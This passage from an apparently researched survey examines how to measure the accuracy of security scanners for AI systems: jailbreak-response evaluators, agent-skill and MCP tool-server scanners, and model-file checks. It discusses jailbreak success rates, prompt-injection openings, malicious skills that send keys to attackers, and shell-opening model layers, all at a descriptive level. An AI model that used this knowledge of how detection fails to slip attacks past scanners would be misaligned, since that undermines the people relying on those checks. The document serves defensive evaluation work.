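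## What can serve as ground truth for testing a scanner

Researchers have used several kinds of reference as ground truth for testing scanners, and each leaves some errors uncounted.

| Reference | Errors it measures | Errors it leaves uncounted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels on saved responses | Wrong verdicts by the evaluator | Weaknesses that the scanner had no attack for | Brokman and colleagues, 1,045 responses |
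| Language-model verifier checked by people | Wrong verdicts, on far more responses | Mistakes that the verifier and evaluator share | *When Scanners Lie*, 200 checks |
| Automated registry verdicts | Disagreement with the registry | Errors that the registry also makes | Koc and colleagues, 67,453 skills |
| Generated malicious samples | Misses on attacks the generator can produce | False positives, and misses on other attacks | Zhao and colleagues, 120 tool servers |
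| Clean and compromised pairs | Failure to tell the two versions apart | Misses on changes that nobody thought to make | *MMSKILLRISK*, 28 clean and 36 compromised skills |
| Confirmed real cases | Misses on known attacks and flaws | Misses on anything still undiscovered | Ali and Case, 41 model files |
| Proof by execution | Misses on weaknesses that a test has triggered | Weaknesses that no test triggered | Sun and colleagues, 130 vulnerable tool servers |

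Running an attack gives the strongest evidence that a weakness exists, because anyone can see that the command ran or the file left the machine. For example, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) records the traffic between an agent and a tool server and uses separate programs to check what happened. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, so running attacks can't establish which samples in a test set are harmless.

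How malicious samples are selected can skew a test set. MalSkillBench, as Truong-Le and colleagues describe it, accepts a generated malicious skill only if the expected behaviour occurs in a sandbox. This keeps out skills that do nothing, but probably also attacks that wait for a certain date or user. A scanner that runs its targets would miss those attacks too, so its recall on such a set may look too high.

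Real cases avoid the artificiality of generated ones, but there are few of them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started from 116 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and found 35 that concerned open-source tool servers. Adding security advisories and issue reports brought the total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Real cases may also be less varied than their number suggests. At least eight of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, about a fifth of the sample, were one person's experiments. They came from one account, and their names all began with "pickle-scanner-bypass". None had any downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner had flagged none of them.

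### Defining success before measuring accuracy

Labels can only be right or wrong relative to a definition. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion for a successful attack from the judge, the person or program that tries to apply it. They argue that a judge's accuracy is meaningless if nobody has stated the criterion. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. They give the example of defining a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that any program could apply perfectly.

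Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for a phishing email that appears to come from a bank. The chatbot declines, but warns the user that convincing phishing emails share an urgent deadline, a link that differs from the bank's address by one letter, and a layout copied from a real notice. Did the attack succeed?

One reasonable criterion counts any information that would help someone carry out the request. Another counts only an email that someone could send. In an invented set of 100 responses, 20 contain a usable email, 20 contain a warning like this one, and 60 are plain refusals. An evaluator flags the emails and the warnings, 40 responses in all:

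| | Any useful help counts | Only a usable email counts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 40 | 20 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 25% |

A second evaluator that flags only the 20 emails would be perfect under the stricter criterion, but its recall under the broader one would be 50%. Which evaluator scores better depends on the criterion, so more labels wouldn't show which to prefer. The tester has to choose a criterion that fits the application. A bank's customer-service chatbot might need the broader one, while a company that teaches people to recognise fraud would want its chatbot to give such warnings.

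The prompts need the same scrutiny as the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers the harmless prompts gets a worse score even if the evaluator correctly recognises every answer.

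The criterion must also specify how many attempts an attacker gets. In one published comparison, an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and another called GCG on 31%. But Generation Exploitation was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, and GCG on only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, collected 50 responses to each, and counted a success on 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

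### When a language model supplies both verdict and reference

Using one language model to check another is circular if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a scanner catches 60 of 100 malicious skills, and the reference model recognises 70, including all of the scanner's 60. Measured against the reference, the scanner's recall is 60 / 70, or 86%, although its true recall is 60%. Shared false alarms also inflate the scanner's measured accuracy, because they are counted as correct flags.

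An incomplete reference can avoid this if its misses are independent of the scanner's. It would then identify about 42 of the 60 skills that the scanner caught and 28 of the 40 that the scanner missed, so the measured recall would be 42 / 70, the correct 60%.

Koc and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the agreement between SkillSpector and the registry's verdicts, since both rely at least partly on language models. People have independently confirmed some of the malicious skills, but the released data doesn't include their labels.

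Using a verifier from another developer, with no access to the scanner's verdicts, reduces the risk of shared mistakes. *When Scanners Lie* used such a verifier, which agreed with a human annotator well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.85). Such human checks have to include responses on which the scanner's evaluator and the verifier agree, because any mistakes they share will be among those responses.

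Ground truth can also come from evidence that the scanner never receives. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tests a scanner that looks for openings for indirect prompt injection using only the descriptions of a server's tools. The researchers chose 20 open-source servers so that they could check the scanner's predictions against the source code and the servers' behaviour when they ran. This check can reveal errors caused by misleading descriptions.

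### Checking the items that the scanner did not flag

Researchers often check a sample of a scanner's flags, because a registry has fewer flagged entries than unflagged ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports 377 vulnerable tool servers in a registry. The researchers checked a random sample of 41 and found four false positives, a precision of 90% (95% confidence interval about 77% to 96%).

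This result doesn't measure recall. At 90% precision, about 340 of the 377 flags are correct. Suppose the registry had another 5,000 servers that the scanner didn't flag. If 1% of those were vulnerable, the scanner would have missed 50, for a recall of 87%. If 10% were vulnerable, it would have missed 500, for a recall of 40%. Only checking a sample of the unflagged servers could show which estimate is closer.

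The same selection can affect a finished benchmark. One collection of confirmed malicious skills began with 98,380 skills from public marketplaces. According to Truong-Le and colleagues, its makers used static analysis to pick out suspicious candidates, ran those in isolated containers, and had two researchers review the results. The researchers never reviewed malicious skills that the static analysis missed, so a scanner that uses similar patterns will do better on this collection than on the marketplaces it came from.

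### Too few malicious items

That collection supplied 157 malicious skills, or about 0.16% of the 98,380. The real share may be higher, but a random sample would still contain very few malicious skills, and recall measured on a few items is imprecise. If a scanner catches 80% of the malicious items in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is:

| Malicious items in the test | Interval |
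|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |

If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a tester would need to label about 63,000 random skills to get 100 malicious ones. Sampling only the unflagged skills is no easier. On ClawHub, 31,853 skills had no flag from any of the three scanners, and the registry rated 50 of those malicious. If those verdicts were right and complete, a random sample of 500 unflagged skills would have a 46% chance of containing no malicious ones. Finding ten malicious skills would take about 6,400 reviews, or more than 1,000 hours at 10 minutes each.

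The practical solution is to collect malicious items separately, measure recall on those and the false positive rate on a large harmless set, and then use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at a realistic prevalence. The harmless set has to be larger than most researchers have used. Bhardwaj's scanner flagged none of 270 benign skills, so its false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.4%. At its reported recall and a prevalence of 0.16%, its precision could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%. Testing about 3,000 benign skills without a false positive would lower the upper limit on the false positive rate to 0.1% and raise the minimum precision to roughly 60%, as long as the recall figure held.

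Near-copies make a test set look larger than it is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 8,414 malicious records for *MaliciousSkillBench*. The records contained 7,539 distinct skills, which fell into 4,588 groups by structural similarity. A confidence interval that treats every record as independent would be too narrow.

### Traps that look dangerous but are safe

*RealVuln*, the benchmark for scanners of ordinary code, has 796 labelled entries in 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications. Of these, 676 are real vulnerabilities and 120 are traps, harmless code chosen because it looks dangerous. In one trap, a login function passes the user's input into a database query. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes the query itself, but the library that builds the query treats the input only as data.

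A flag matches an entry if it names the right file and an acceptable type of weakness, and falls within ten lines of the labelled code. Each entry can match only once. If a flag could match both a vulnerability and a trap, the scanner gets credit for the vulnerability. Flags that match nothing count as false positives.

Most false positives in the results came from unlabelled code, not traps. The top-ranked scanner, Kolega.Dev, had a recall of 80.9% and a precision of 38.8%, or about 550 correct flags and 860 false ones. Even if it flagged all 120 traps, at least 740 of its false positives were in code that nobody had labelled. Some of those may be real flaws that the labellers overlooked. Traps therefore test for particular mistakes well, but the remaining flags still need review.

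The applications also contain about one vulnerability for every 30 lines, far more than ordinary software, so precision would probably be lower on a typical project.

An equivalent for AI scanners would need traps for each kind of target. Pairing each trap with a similar item that really is weak or malicious would make the test harder to pass by accident:

| Target | Safe item | Weak or malicious twin |
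|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A refusal that quotes the harmful request | A refusal followed by the requested content |
| Agent | A database query that the user's task requires | The same query, with the results emailed to an attacker |
| Tool server | A shell command built from a fixed list of options | A shell command built from any text the caller supplies |
| Agent skill | A script that sends an access key to the service that issued it | A script that sends the key to an unrelated address |
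| Model file | A Keras Lambda layer that rescales numbers | A Lambda layer that opens a command shell |

The scanner would get a point only if it flagged the second item in a pair and not the first. Flagging everything would score zero, and flagging at random would score at most 25% on average. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* includes a small test of this kind. JFrog's scanner marked both malicious and benign Lambda layers as unsafe, so it would score zero on those pairs.

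Testing on harmless items that are hard to classify can reveal differences between scanners that perform similarly on malicious ones. *SkillSentry* (2026) compared its new scanner, also called SkillSentry, with Cisco's scanner using a language model. On one benchmark, SkillSentry caught 96.1% of the harmful skills and Cisco's scanner caught 97.0%. The benchmark's benign skills included many that legitimately need broad powers. SkillSentry flagged 4.15% of the benign skills, while Cisco's scanner flagged 53.7%. SkillSentry's developers ran this comparison.

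### What a sound comparison would require

A fair test of several scanners would have to meet these conditions:

- At least two people label each item against a written criterion, without access to any scanner's results, and the testers publish how often the labels differed. Where a weakness can be triggered safely, the testers trigger it.
- The harmless items come from real use, and people have checked them. Wang and colleagues accepted only 2,251 of 48,217 candidate benign skills. They set aside those whose main evidence was that no scanner or marketplace had flagged them, since such a set would favour the scanners that had done the filtering. Even so, two sources supplied 94% of the accepted skills.
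- Some sources are new to every scanner. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports 95.6% recall and a 3.3% false positive rate on families of attack absent from its training data. That is a useful test of recall, but Wang and colleagues' classifier made most of its extra false positives on harmless skills from new sources, which a split by attack family doesn't test.
- The testers fix each scanner's version, rules, language model and threshold before they open the test set, as Truong-Le and colleagues did with their thresholds. *RealVuln* also publishes digital fingerprints of its labels and prompt, so that others can detect changes.
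- Each scanner runs several times, and the results include failed scans. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 applications in *RealVuln*, whose main score treats the other seven as scans that found nothing.
- A flag counts as a detection only if it identifies the actual fault. People review the flags that match no label before the testers count them as false.
- The testers report recall and the false positive rate for each class of weakness and each kind of target. VIPER-MCP's high overall recall, for example, would mislead someone whose servers mostly use databases, because it doesn't look for SQL injection.

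A single overall score also depends on how it weights false positives against missed findings. By F1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads *RealVuln* with 60.9, and Kolega.Dev scores 52.4. By F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, Kolega.Dev leads with 73.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 51.7. The researchers who chose F3 as the main measure also make Kolega.Dev. They disclose this, and readers can use the published data to recalculate the ranking with other weights.

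### Benchmarks that meet part of the specification

SkillTrustBench contains 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 marketplace skills and has a public leaderboard. The leaderboard in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) covers only one scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, run with different language models, so it can help users of that scanner choose a model but doesn't compare competing scanners. Tencent makes AI-Infra-Guard and helped build the benchmark.

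*MaliciousSkillBench* comes closer in some respects because it uses fixed versions of its sources and keeps some of them out of training. However, its scanner test leaves out the skills' scripts, and its labels come from the original collections, whose standards of evidence differ.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run a series of exercises called SATE, in which developers of ordinary code analysers run their tools on a common set of programs and NIST analyses the results. According to *RealVuln*, only 8% to 30% of the warnings in two of these exercises were relevant to security, depending on the tool and programming language. A similar exercise for AI scanners could keep some of its test items private, so that developers couldn't tune their scanners to them. It would also have to repeat the tests as the language models inside the scanners changed.
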